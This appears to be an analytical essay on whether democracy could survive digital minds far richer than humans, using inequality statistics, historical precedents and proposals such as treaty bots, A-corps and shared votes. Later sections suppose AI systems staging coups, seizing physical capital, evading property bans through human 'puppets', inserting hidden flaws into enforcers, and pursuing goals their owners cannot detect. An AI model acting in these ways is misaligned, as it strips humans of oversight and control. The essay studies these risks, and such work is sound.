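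But it is hard to tell how much of this anger the guarantees caused. About a third of South Africa's workforce is unemployed, and many voters blame corruption. In Chile, huge protests in 2019 began over a rise in metro fares and grew into a demand for a new constitution. In 2020, 78% voted to write one, but voters rejected a left-wing draft in 2022 and a conservative one in 2023. Voters thus reluctantly kept the much-amended text of 1980, and democracy survived the dispute.

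### Guarantees for a weak minority

The protected groups in Chile, Britain and South Africa were rich, and they had soldiers, capital or skills that the new governments needed. Guarantees may work less well for people who cannot hurt the majority by resisting or leaving. The evidence comes from individual histories rather than a large dataset, and many of those histories are discouraging.

A rich minority that loses its political strength can also lose its legal protections and property, as white Zimbabweans did. The independence settlement of 1979 reserved 20 of 100 parliamentary seats for them for seven years and protected their land for ten. Parliament abolished the seats in 1987 and weakened the protection of land in 1990. From 2000, the government and its supporters seized most white-owned commercial farms.

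Poorer minorities have lost rights while constitutional guarantees against discrimination were in force. The US constitution has forbidden states to deny the vote on grounds of race since 1870. Louisiana still used literacy and property tests to cut the number of registered black voters from about 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. The federal government did little to stop such practices until the 1960s. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, became independent in 1948 with a constitution that banned laws discriminating against any one community. Within a year, parliament passed a citizenship law that left most Tamil plantation workers of Indian descent stateless, and the courts upheld it.

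Other guarantees for poor or small minorities have lasted. India has reserved parliamentary seats since 1950 for Dalits, whom higher castes once treated as untouchable. The reservation was meant to expire after ten years, but parliament has repeatedly extended it, most recently to 2030. Dalits are about a sixth of the population, so parties compete for their votes. The Swedish-speaking people of Åland, a group of Finnish islands, are far too few to influence national elections. Finland has protected their language and their control of land since the early 1920s, under a settlement that the League of Nations approved. Sweden had a strong interest in seeing Finland keep to it.

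## How far statistics on human societies can be extended to digital members

Of the equations fitted to human countries, Rau and Stokes's equation for democratic erosion is the easiest to use for estimating whether a democracy would survive much richer digital members, because its simplest version needs only a Gini coefficient. But the predicted risk depends heavily on how many digital members there are, and it can be low even when the humans have almost nothing.

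### Inequality beyond the range of the data

In Rau and Stokes's data, Gini coefficients ran from the twenties in countries such as Sweden to about 62 in South Africa, on a 100-point scale, and the United States was more unequal than 60% of the democracies. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023) gives typical national Gini ranges of 25 to 45 for income and 50 to 80 for wealth.

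The gap between humans and digital minds could be much larger. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) consider a future in which humans get 0.01% of all resources and the rest goes to beings that could get far more well-being from the same resources. They think humans might find this at least 90% as desirable as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. In the countries that Rau and Stokes studied, someone with a hundredth of the average income would have been destitute, so the data cannot show how people behave when they live very comfortably but have a tiny fraction of what most others have.

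### The Gini coefficient with two groups

Suppose humans are a share *p* of the members and receive a share *q* of all income, and everyone within each group earns the same. The Gini coefficient is half the average income difference between two members picked at random, divided by the mean income. If the mean is 1, each human earns *q*/*p* and each digital member earns (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). Two random picks produce one human and one digital member with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and otherwise the difference is zero. The Gini is therefore

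*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) − *q*/*p*] = *p*(1 − *q*) − *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* − *q*.

In his lecture slides *Inequality between individuals*, Zucman gives the example of a country where the poorest 90% and the richest 10% each receive half of all income. Its Gini coefficient is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40.

The next table applies the formula to two imaginary communities and enters the results into Rau and Stokes's equation.

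| Humans' share of members | Humans' share of income | Digital member's income compared with a human's | Gini | Chance of being in erosion in a given year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | About 9,800 times | 98 | 84% |
| 1% | 0.01% | About 100 times | 1 | 0.8% |

These percentages come from applying the equation to communities it was never meant to describe. They are neither forecasts nor Rau and Stokes's own figures. In both communities, a human has about a hundredth of the average income, yet the equation gives an 84% chance of erosion in one and about a fifth of Sweden's chance in the other.

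The 84% figure is an extreme extrapolation, because a Gini of 98 is about as far above South Africa's as South Africa's is above Sweden's. Even if the equation is exactly right about the United States, the usual margin of error in its slope means that the chance of erosion at a Gini of 98 could be anything from about 41% to 97%. This range also assumes that the curve keeps its shape. A straight line through the estimates for the United States and South Africa would reach only about 65%.

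The 0.8% figure has a different problem, which better data on human countries would not fix. When digital members are 99% of the community, nearly every random pair consists of two digital members with equal incomes, so the Gini is close to zero. The Gini is also insensitive to small groups in human societies. A poor minority that makes up 4% of a population could lose all its income and raise the national Gini by no more than about four points.

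The problem is easier to see if the income gap stays the same, so in the next table every digital member earns 100 times as much as a human.

| Digital members per 1,000 humans | Gini | Chance of erosion from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 49 | 16% |
| 100 | 82 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 49 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1.3% |

A community with one digital member gets the same score as a community with 10,000. But the single digital member receives about 9% of all income and can easily be outvoted. The 10,000 together receive 99.9% of all income and, if they can vote, have 10 of every 11 votes.

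Incomes within each group would vary. *Note on the Relationship between Top Income Shares and the Gini Coefficient* (Alvaredo, 2010) gives a general formula for two groups whose incomes do not overlap. It takes the Gini within each group, multiplies it by that group's shares of population and income, and adds the results to the Gini between the groups. If humans were 99% of members with 1% of income, a rise in the Gini among humans from 25 to 60 would add only about a third of a point to the overall Gini. If humans were 1% of members, the overall Gini would almost entirely measure inequality among digital minds. If the Gini among digital minds was 40, the erosion equation would give about a 10% chance of erosion, and the result would be almost the same if the humans had no income.

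### What counts as one member

These calculations assume a known number of digital members. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection and works with several systems from other companies. The original and its copies might be eighteen agents or one. They might also form a single agent with some of the outside systems, if all of them pursue the same goal. Agents can last only a few minutes, or have all their parts replaced over several years. Nobody can yet read an AI system's goals reliably from its internal workings, so it is hard to tell whether two copies still have the same goals.

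Philosophers have proposed several rules for counting digital minds. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) treats each running instance of a system as a separate subject, but allows that instances sharing information might form a larger whole. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that a single widely used model could contain one potential moral patient (a being whose interests matter for its own sake) per active conversation or per persistent instance. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) adds that language models may host more than one kind of mind.

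The choice of rule can reverse the apparent inequality. Suppose 1,000 humans earn 1 each, and one AI model, with everything that runs on it, earns 9,000.

| Counting rule | Digital members | Gini | Chance of erosion from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 1 | 90 | 75% |
| Each long-running instance | 100 | 81 | 62% |
| Each conversation | 9,000 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Each short task | 99,000 | 9 | 1.3% |

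In the last row, the average human is eleven times as rich as the average digital member, although the money and the machines are the same in every row. A rich digital mind could also lower the Gini deliberately by dividing its fortune among 9,000 copies that share its goals, without giving the humans anything. If two rich minds merged, the average digital member would become richer without any money changing hands.

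Pausing a mind creates a similar difficulty. If 100 humans earn the same amount and the community also counts 100 stored copies with no income, the Gini index is 50, even though nobody is in need.

Some researchers avoid deciding what an individual is. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) counts the roles that AI systems fill, so a model that acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred minds. He estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s, but the plausible range covers several orders of magnitude. His definition relies on visible traits such as stable goals and a consistent personality, so it would include systems that no country would consider admitting as members. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed experts on when the combined capacity of digital minds for welfare would match that of a given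 number of humans. They could answer without counting individual digital minds, but such a count is necessary to draw up an electoral roll or calculate a Gini coefficient.

### What counts as income

Statisticians often adjust incomes for need, since a family of four needs more than one person living alone. *The Gini coefficient reveals more* (Lambert and Decoster, 2005) analyses the effect of rescaling the incomes of one of two groups in this way. The rescaling changes the overlap between the groups' incomes, which is one component of the Gini.

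The adjustment for digital members could be very large. In an earlier example, a human and a digital mind each earned 100, but the human needed 80 to live and the digital mind needed 5. In a community with equal numbers of each, the Gini is zero for income, 33 for the money left after necessities, and 44 for income divided by the cost of living.

Accounting rules do not settle which figure to use. A digital mind's electricity could reasonably be treated like a company's electricity, which the company deducts before calculating its profit, or like a household's food, which the household cannot deduct from its income.

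For a digital mind that thinks faster than humans, income per calendar year is probably a better guide to political power than income per year of its own experience. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human and earns 100,000 a year earns 100 for each year it experiences. It may feel no richer than a human who earns 100 a year, but it can buy a thousand times as much advertising before the next election.

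### Conditions that never varied

Even if researchers solved all these measurement problems, they would still have no human data on some of the most important differences between humans and digital minds. A statistical study estimates a factor's effect by comparing cases with more of it to cases with less. Some facts about the rich were the same in every country and year, so no such study can show how much democracy depended on them.

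In past societies, the rich needed other people to work and fight for them. Even oil-rich dictatorships had to recruit soldiers and police. Bostrom and Shulman argue that several groups in society should jointly control any autonomous military force, to prevent AI-enabled coups. They also point out that massacring a human population destroys the country's production, whereas a conqueror who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can keep the hardware running and take over its production. Rich digital members might therefore need less protection from human workers but more from each other.

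In past human societies, the rich died, and their heirs divided their fortunes and sometimes wasted them. Political settlements, such as the constitutions that dictatorships left behind, also weakened as the people who made them died. A digital mind that helped write a constitution might still be there to defend it centuries later.

Digital minds might also live through political events much faster. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept happening at their historical intervals, but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. A democracy with a 1% yearly risk of breakdown lasts a century on average. If politics ran a thousand times faster and the risk kept pace, it would last about five weeks. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because elections, construction and the movement of armies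 take time however fast anyone thinks. But the calendar year may still be the wrong unit for applying risks from the human record to digital minds.

**The rich had the same basic needs as everyone else.** In the summer of 1858, the stench of sewage in the Thames became unbearable inside the Houses of Parliament, and members quickly passed a law to fund new sewers for London. Rich people could often pay to avoid such problems, but seldom completely. Digital members would need electricity, cooling and hardware, but might not need breathable air.

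Human rulers have changed electorates by extending the vote or taking away citizenship, but no one has been able to produce thousands of new adults in an afternoon. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society will have to regulate their creation or modify the rule of one person, one vote. They make a similar point about welfare payments. A fund that pays $1,000 each to 1,000 members can pay only $10 each after 99,000 copies have joined. Ordinary population growth would take generations to create that problem.

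### Corporations as a partial test

Corporations are the closest thing in the human record to rich artificial members without votes. They have no bodily needs, some have lasted for centuries, and one owner can register hundreds of subsidiaries. Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, they have been free to spend unlimited sums on political advertising in the United States, as long as they do not coordinate it with candidates.

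Democracies have long lived with corporations, which is some evidence that a democracy can survive rich artificial persons that do not age and can multiply. But corporations can almost never vote, so they provide little evidence about digital members who can. The City of London, the capital's small financial district, is a partial exception. Businesses there appoint people to vote in local elections, and the number depends on the size of their workforce. An owner therefore gains less from registering more companies without hiring anyone than if every company had the same number of votes.

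The comparison with corporations is weaker in other respects, because people own and mostly run them. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware requires company directors to be human. Employees can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and shareholders are citizens who breathe the same air as everyone else. Inequality researchers count dividends as shareholders' income rather than treating companies as extra people, and some studies assign undistributed profits to shareholders too. If a digital mind owned itself, researchers would have no human shareholder to assign its income to.

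Even a corporation with its own army depended on people. By the 1850s the East India Company ruled much of India and had more than 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. Many of these soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the following year the British Parliament transferred the company's territories to the crown. The company's power was limited by its need for human soldiers and its subordination to a government it did not control. These limits might not apply to digital members with automated forces. The case does not show whether democracy could survive such a company, because India was not a democracy.

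Arbel and colleagues propose keeping AI systems under human control through "A-corps", companies that AI systems would run, as in the Delaware proposal, but that identifiable humans would have to own. The AI systems in charge would risk losing the company's money and computing power if they shared control with systems that had other goals. Arbel and colleagues expect that this risk, together with the failure of badly run A-corps, would sort AI systems into stable units with coherent goals. The law could then count companies without first deciding how many minds each contained.

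This might solve the counting problem for lawsuits and taxes, but not for votes or welfare, since one A-corp could contain thousands of minds or none. As long as the human owners could take the profits or close the company, much of its wealth would really be theirs. Inequality would then be mainly between humans who owned A-corps and humans who did not, so the existing research would be more useful.

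Arbel and colleagues acknowledge the worry that A-corps could speed up a transfer of power from humans to AI systems. They reply that governments could tax the A-corps and redistribute the proceeds, and that humans would keep the vote. These safeguards would work only if voters could make the government tax very rich and well-advised interests, which is uncertain even when those interests are human, and if owners could tell when an AI manager was pursuing goals of its own.

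### Checking the conditions of each mechanism

The theories behind the statistics are easier to extend to digital members than the statistics are. Each theory describes a mechanism that depends on certain conditions, and researchers can check whether a community of humans and digital minds would meet those conditions without calculating its Gini coefficient.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a commitment problem arises when one group has power now, may lose it later, and cannot be held to its promises in the meantime. Digital minds could be on either side of such a bargain. But Bostrom and Shulman suggest that mutually distrustful parties might build "treaty bots", AI systems designed to enforce an agreement. If both sides could verify that a treaty bot was reliable and neither could switch it off, the group in power could be held to its promises. A change of constitution would then no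 longer be the only way to make a promise credible.

Poor people have difficulty organising a revolt because each of them would rather let others take the risks. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copying an AI system whose goals make no reference to itself produces many agents with identical aims. Such copies would have no private interest in avoiding the risks, and might be willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. A theory that assumes large groups struggle to act together would therefore predict their behaviour poorly, however well it describes peasants or factory workers.

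Even if a mixed community of humans and digital minds met every condition of a theory about human societies, the theory would be no better supported than it was among humans. For example, most of the democratic breakdowns that Haggard and Kaufman studied did not fit the theory that rich people overthrow democracies to escape redistribution, so that theory could not justify a confident prediction about a mixed community.

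## What each mechanism implies for humans and much richer digital members

The theory that rich people overthrow democracies to escape redistribution predicts a coup if digital members are few and very rich. If they are the majority, it predicts no redistribution, and so no motive for a coup. The tax model used earlier, in which everyone pays the same rate, the government normally pays everyone the same transfer, and higher rates waste more income, shows why. The table applies that model to imaginary communities. The calculations are not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Robinson did not make them.

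| Who votes | Digital members' share of income | What the majority wants | Tax | Share of income that digital members lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% humans, 1% digital members | 99% | As much as it can get | 99% | 98% |
| 99% humans, 1% digital members | 99% | To raise the humans' share of income from 1% to 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% humans, 99% digital members | 99.99% | As much as it can get | 0% | 0% |
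| Humans only | 99% | As much as it can get, with transfers only to humans | 99% | 99% |

### Taxes and the motive for a coup

If mean income is 100, each human's income in the top row rises from about 1 to about 50, while each digital member's falls from 9,900 to about 150. If a coup to prevent this cost the digital members a full year's income, they would recover that cost in about a year. If humans wanted only to double their share of income, recovering it would take nearly a century.

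Human voters have seldom taken as much as the model predicts, and democracies have not reliably made incomes more equal. Both findings favour the modest case. But these humans would be more tempted than any voters before them, because they could raise their incomes fiftyfold. The poor in the most unequal of the earlier examples could raise theirs by about a third.

In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) applied his theory to automation and gave a reason to doubt that the rich would resort to a coup. Of 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, none happened in a country with an income per head above $10,000. Like Przeworski, Boix thinks wealthy people tolerate higher taxes because an extra dollar matters little to them. But he had human owners in mind, and a digital mind that pays to think faster could lose nearly half of the life it would have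 experienced if it lost half its income.

Boix also expects AI to make wealth more mobile, because digital know-how is useful almost anywhere. If digital members could move their income abroad at a cost of 5%, human voters would keep the tax at about 5%, which would still raise a human's income from 1 to nearly 6. If a coup to end the tax cost digital members a year's income, they would need 20 years of tax savings to recover it.

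However, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives a reason to think that much of this wealth would be hard to move. The paper defines transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In its model, AI software then becomes so plentiful that nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital, such as computer chips and robots. Digital members who owned existing data centres would be rather like Boix's landowners, although they could build the next data centre in another country.

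If digital members are 99% of voters and receive 99.99% of income, the median voter earns slightly more than the mean and gains nothing from an equal transfer. Even if the majority could limit the transfer to its own members, the model's tax would be 0.01%, because humans have so little income to tax. Humans would then be safe from taxation mainly because they were poor, and they might not be safe if they owned land or energy that digital members wanted. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would give a digital supermajority control of both transfer payments and property law.

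The old argument about the middle class also applies to these cases. *When the Robots Rise*, in The National Interest, argues that automation could leave a small upper class that relies on machines and a large lower class with little to offer employers. With no middle class between them, the article argues, elites would turn against democracy because they would have too much to lose.

Digital minds with moderate incomes could fill that gap. Suppose that, out of 100 voters, 39 are humans who earn 1 each, 60 are digital minds who earn 80 each, and one is a digital mind who earns 5,161. The median voter wants a 20% tax. The richest member loses about 20% of its income, and each human's income rises from 1 to about 19. Humans would benefit from inequality among digital minds, as long as the government paid everyone the same transfer.

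A government might instead spend the money wherever it did the most good. As Shulman and Bostrom note, it would then favour digital minds with low living costs, because a sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year.

### If nobody needs human workers or soldiers

Human voters could win an election and still be unable to enforce the result. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and economies have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. They think this dependence may matter more than voting, which is the visible form of control.

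AI could weaken democracy in several ways. Unions lose leverage when employers can replace strikers with AI. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. Human soldiers and police can refuse an order or let a hated government fall, but automated forces might do neither, and better surveillance could stop protests before they grow. Elections might continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

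In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, humans would keep their *de jure* power but lose their *de facto* power. Even modest demands might then be risky. If humans were asking for just 1% of digital members' income, and a coup cost those members a week's income instead of a year's, they would recover the loss in about two years.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an online essay series. They compare labour-replacing AI to oil in a rentier state, where the government lives off resource income and does not need its citizens' work. Powerful people who earn their revenue from AI would get no return from paying for other people's schooling, wages or welfare, so they would stop. Drago and Laine predict that this would undermine the social contract that supports democracy, and warn that it could freeze today's power structures, leaving people no way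 to rise.

Neither work's argument depends on digital minds owning anything. The same loss of leverage could follow if a few humans owned all the AI. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an early version of one of the essays, counts factories and data centres as capital, along with money. It is less concerned with inequality among humans than with society losing its reasons to care about people in general.

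Oil wealth has not always impoverished citizens or ended democracy, which weakens the comparison with oil states. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent oil money on public jobs, health care and subsidies while allowing citizens little political power. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models, wrongly groups these two countries with Venezuela as places where most citizens live in abject poverty. Norway also has large oil revenues and has remained a democracy, but its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. These cases suggest that humans might live comfortably without much influence, and that it matters whether voters control the new revenue from the beginning. *Position* similarly urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so.

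Pensioners also count against the argument. They do little paid work and cannot threaten to strike, but democracies spend a great deal on them. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But most workers have elderly relatives and expect to grow old themselves. Digital members would have no such reason to identify with humans.

The argument also assumes that AI will replace nearly all human work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys expert opinion and describes a broad group who expect AI to take over many tasks without transforming civilisation. Some of them expect only partial automation, and others think people will remain in the economy as owners and consumers. In 2021, Boix thought the most likely outcome was "quasi-automation", in which firms still need highly skilled workers. Those workers would keep some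 power to disrupt production, but they might side with the owners in a dispute over taxes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption is a serious gap in these scenarios, because people would lose their leverage in stages. Workers facing replacement could strike, vote and riot before employers and governments stopped needing them, and might slow the technology down or win guarantees.

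von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, argues more broadly that modern democracy arose under unusual conditions that may not last. Dependence on human labour is a plausible example, but the historical evidence does not show that it was essential, since many of the rulers in Haggard and Kaufman's study gave up power without a threat from the poor.

### Rich digital minds without votes

Digital minds who owned property but had no vote would resemble the wealthy outgroups in Ansell and Samuels's theory, except that the human electorate, rather than a ruler, might seize their property. In the tax model, human voters would take 99% of the digital minds' income and distribute it only to humans.

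Equal votes would barely help digital minds if they were few. With 1% of the votes, they would qualify for the transfer, but their loss would fall only from 99% of their income to 98%. If they were 99% of voters, they could reduce the tax to zero. A small group of rich digital minds would therefore have more reason to ask for votes in proportion to property, a veto over taxes or a constitutional limit than for one vote each. Each of these would give them more protection than an ordinary human voter has. This fits the historical results, in which the theory explained votes for property owners better than votes for everyone.

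A large group of digital members would have reason to ask for equal votes, and humans would have more reason to refuse than British landowners had in the nineteenth century. The landowners could extend the vote to manufacturers and still keep most seats in Parliament for decades, but humans who admitted a digital majority could lose control at the next election.

Digital minds would also need some way to put pressure on humans. If they did most of a community's work, they could threaten to strike, much as human workers once could. But humans might still control the electricity supply and the buildings that housed the computers. In that case, the digital minds' share of income would be a poor guide to who would win a conflict.

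The theory predicts little pressure for representation if digital minds think their property is as safe as a corporation's. That security could also lead AI systems to defend the law. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI-run companies that profit from trade would have a reason to act together against a rogue AI that threatened that trade. The same interest could unite them against human voters who wanted to confiscate their assets.

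A ban on AI property might prevent a wealthy outgroup from forming, but only if AI systems couldn't evade it. Growiec and colleagues suggest that AI systems could gain control of wealth through legal rights, through human "puppets" or by operating illegally. Digital minds who held wealth illegally would have even more to fear from the government, and no court would protect them.

All of this assumes that digital minds would want to keep their property, as merchants did. Unlike merchants, though, digital minds have builders who might be able to choose some of the minds' goals. A digital mind that did not want to accumulate anything might accept taxation without representation, but its builders could not easily prove that it would continue to do so.

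### A boundary between humans and digital minds

The boundary between humans and digital minds could be even harder to cross than an ethnic one. Unlike a poor person who hopes to become rich, a human worker cannot hope to become a mind that runs a thousand times faster and never retires.

Humans might be able to join the richer digital group, however. Bostrom and Shulman think a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious and could count as the survival of the person. They also think everyone should have a claim to a "fantastically good life", including opportunities to become something more than human. The effect on democracy would depend on the price of emulation. If only rich humans could afford it, the human group would lose its wealthiest members, and those who remained would have even more in common with each other.

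A mixed community could also meet Houle's condition that incomes within each group are fairly equal. Copies of the same digital mind might have similar incomes and goals. Growiec and colleagues describe a "dual" economy in which AI systems own a growing share of capital while the human economy grows slowly. They expect inequality among humans to rise at first and perhaps fall later. In Houle's theory, that fall would make humans more likely to unite against digital members, even if it seemed good in itself.

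If half of all humans owned shares in companies run by digital minds, a tax on those companies would divide humans. Digital minds with different goals might also disagree about taxes, war or energy, and seek human allies. Such divisions within each group would reduce the danger, but laws that reserved voting, jobs or welfare for one kind of mind would reinforce the boundary between humans and digital minds.

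If a few digital members were rich and most members were human and poorer, the closest precedent may be Malaysia in 1969, where leaders of the poorer majority suspended parliament. The rich members would be the victims of democracy's breakdown. But Malaysia's Chinese business owners could not have replaced the army or kept the economy going alone. Digital members who could do both would have less reason to compromise.

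Rich groups with their own territory have sometimes tried to secede. Digital minds would not need a historic homeland to secede if they could find land, energy and hardware elsewhere. Bostrom and Shulman note that most of the solar system's resources lie in space, and that a society with access to them could quickly outgrow one without. If digital members left peacefully, democracy among the remaining humans could survive, with little inequality between humans and digital minds inside the country. But the humans would live beside a much stronger neighbour whose decisions they could not vote on.

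### Resentful human voters

A leader who promised to take the country back from digital owners could erode democracy as Chávez did. The courts would be an obvious target because they would enforce the owners' contracts and property rights.

Bell and Korinek (2024) write in *AI's economic peril to democracy* that AI-driven inequality could threaten democracy through both popular discontent and the influence of elites. *AI's Economic Peril* (2023), the version in the *Journal of Democracy*, adds that a weakened democracy might adopt policies that increase inequality, which would then weaken democracy further.

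The effect of resentment would depend on the human share of the electorate. If humans were 99 of 100 voters, a leader could attack digital members, lose the votes of 48 humans and still win. If humans were 55 of 100 and every digital voter opposed the leader, winning would take 51 of the 55 humans, so the leader would have a strong reason to turn the election into a test of loyalty to humanity. If humans were 45 of 100, they could not win even by voting together, and they might stop accepting elections whose results they could predict. Digital voters could also elect a leader who removed protections for humans. That would then be the most likely source of democratic erosion, and human resentment would explain little of it.

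Boix is more optimistic about rich democracies because politicians who want to win elections must respond to voters' problems, a process he calls "re-equilibration". Parties might pay for retraining, share out the gains from AI or slow its introduction before anger endangered democracy. Boix expects this to work only if the shock is not too sudden or large, and he warns that it fails if wealthy interests capture the politicians.

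Rau and Stokes found that national income gave little protection against democratic erosion, though prosperity might still reduce resentment. Humans with perfect health and every material comfort might care much less that digital minds were richer, or they might care more about status once they had everything else. No past society has been rich enough to show which is more likely.

### When most political money is digital

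Digital members might not need a coup if they could defend their wealth through ordinary politics. If humans and digital members each spent 0.1% of their income on political campaigns, digital members with 99% of income would outspend humans by 99 to 1. They would also have a reason to spend more, because a digital member facing a 98% loss to a tax could spend a tenth of its income every year on lobbying to avoid it and still come out far ahead.

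Political donations in the United States are already unequal. Boix reports that the richest 0.01% of American households gave between 10% and 15% of contributions to federal campaigns until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012. They gave about as much as trade unions in the 1980s and four times as much by 2012. Boix expects the owners of AI to use their growing wealth in similar ways, and perhaps to seek laws that keep out competitors.

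Digital minds could do more of their own lobbying and tax planning. A human billionaire has to hire tax lawyers, but a digital mind might copy itself and have the copies do the work. The copies could also read every proposed regulation and write to every legislator at little extra cost. If human officials used AI systems to check the copies' work, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the officials' independence would depend on who had built those systems and what their goals were.

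The threat to withhold investment could also become much stronger. Private investors are usually divided, and they depend on local workers and customers. If digital members made nearly all investments and acted together, they could refuse to build anything new and stop economic growth without breaking any law.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that reliable AI advisers could also help ordinary voters judge complicated policies with little effort, which would give politicians more reason to solve real problems. They recommend limiting people's exposure to very persuasive AI and using AI guardians to help them assess arguments. They also compare restrictions on AI speech to campaign finance laws, which limit how far billionaires and corporations can use money to be heard.

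If wealth defence succeeded, the coup that the redistribution theory predicts might not happen, because digital members would leave elections alone once elections no longer threatened their property. Standard measures of democracy might barely change, even though human voters could not get the taxes they wanted.

This mechanism would matter less if rich digital members made up a majority of voters, at least in conflicts with humans. If most digital voters were poor, rich digital members would have the same reason to defend their wealth against poor ones as human oligarchs have against other humans.

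### Proposals for sharing wealth and votes

Shulman and Bostrom present the division mentioned earlier, with 99.99% of all resources for digital minds and 0.01% for humans, as a compromise between giving everything to one side or the other. Humans might like it nearly as much as having everything. For a utilitarian who wants resources to produce the most well-being, it would be about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom therefore recommend making the compromise more likely and both extremes less likely.

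In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest a larger minimum share for humans. Existing humanity might control something like 10% of all accessible resources, spread widely, although they think the case for this is weaker than the case for a very good life for everyone. In the earlier example, a tax limited to 10% would raise each human's income from 1 to about 10 and cost the digital members about 10% of theirs. If a coup to end the tax cost them a year's income, they would need about ten years of avoided tax to recover it.

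Someone would also have to enforce the division of resources. Shulman and Bostrom regard this as the harder problem, because faster and more capable minds would outnumber humans. They suggest, among other things, creating a large majority of digital minds who live well and want to preserve human rights and property. Those minds would also have to pass that commitment on to the next generation. Shulman and Bostrom compare protecting humans at some expense to supporting the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

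Most theories of class conflict assume that the rich want to keep what they have. The proposal changes that assumption, so it might work even if humans had no leverage left. But it raises the question of whether it is ethical to design minds to consent to such an arrangement. It also requires builders to know what goals a digital mind really has, and whether those goals would survive copying and later changes.

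Bostrom and Shulman's treaty bots face a similar problem. If both sides build the enforcer together, the less capable side may miss a hidden flaw the other has inserted. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting the less capable side design it and the more capable side inspect it. Humans would then be in charge of the design, but the arrangement would fail if they could not build an enforcer capable enough for the task.

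One person, one vote could not survive if anyone could make unlimited numbers of loyal minds, so Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies of themselves could share a single vote with them. A digital mind that made 999 copies of itself would then have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy. Society could also issue a limited number of permits for new minds, or require their creators to set aside enough money to support them.

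Vote-sharing would stop digital minds from taking over an election by copying themselves. But it could also return the community to the top row of the table, where a human majority faces a few rich groups of copies and has a strong reason to tax them. Rules that protect human votes may therefore make rich digital members more hostile to democracy, unless other rules protect their property. Limits on taxation would do this, as they did for some human elites, but they would again leave the majority with less than it wanted.

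In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and colleagues put more trust in ordinary government. They ask critics who fear that AI-run companies would disempower humans to compare such companies with the likely alternative, in which a few technology firms keep most of the gains. Taxes on AI-run companies could support displaced workers or fund a basic income. These taxes might do less harm than taxes on people, because AI systems may not choose leisure over work when taxed. Human voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors, let AI-run companies grow only if they had good safety records, or require varied training methods so that AI systems did not all have the same goals.

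These measures work only if voters' decisions still bind the companies. That is more plausible where humans own the companies and cast the votes than in a community where digital minds own themselves. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, votes could stop binding the companies even while humans still owned them.

Growiec and colleagues survey a wide range of redistributive policies and favour spreading the income from physical capital, either through taxes on capital that fund a universal basic income or through "universal basic capital", which gives every person a share in the capital itself. Owners could try to avoid the tax or move their capital abroad, and they would have an incentive to oppose higher payments. A personal share would grow with the economy, but people would have to be barred from selling it, or ownership could become concentrated again. Boix also considered giving everyone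 capital at birth, perhaps funded by a tax on robots, and letting them manage it and spend the returns.

Shares would help humans most if humans received them before digital minds owned nearly everything. In the dual economy that Growiec and colleagues describe, AI systems respect human property but reinvest and grow faster, so the human share of capital approaches zero. A stake in the growing AI economy might stop that decline, but a fixed stake in human-owned firms would not.

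Growiec and colleagues also warn that sufficiently capable AI might disregard human property rights and seize all physical capital, perhaps in a conflict over energy, land or minerals. It could then set human incomes at any level, including zero. In the rest of their analysis, they assume humanity avoids this outcome, because no tax or system of shares would work if humans could not enforce it.
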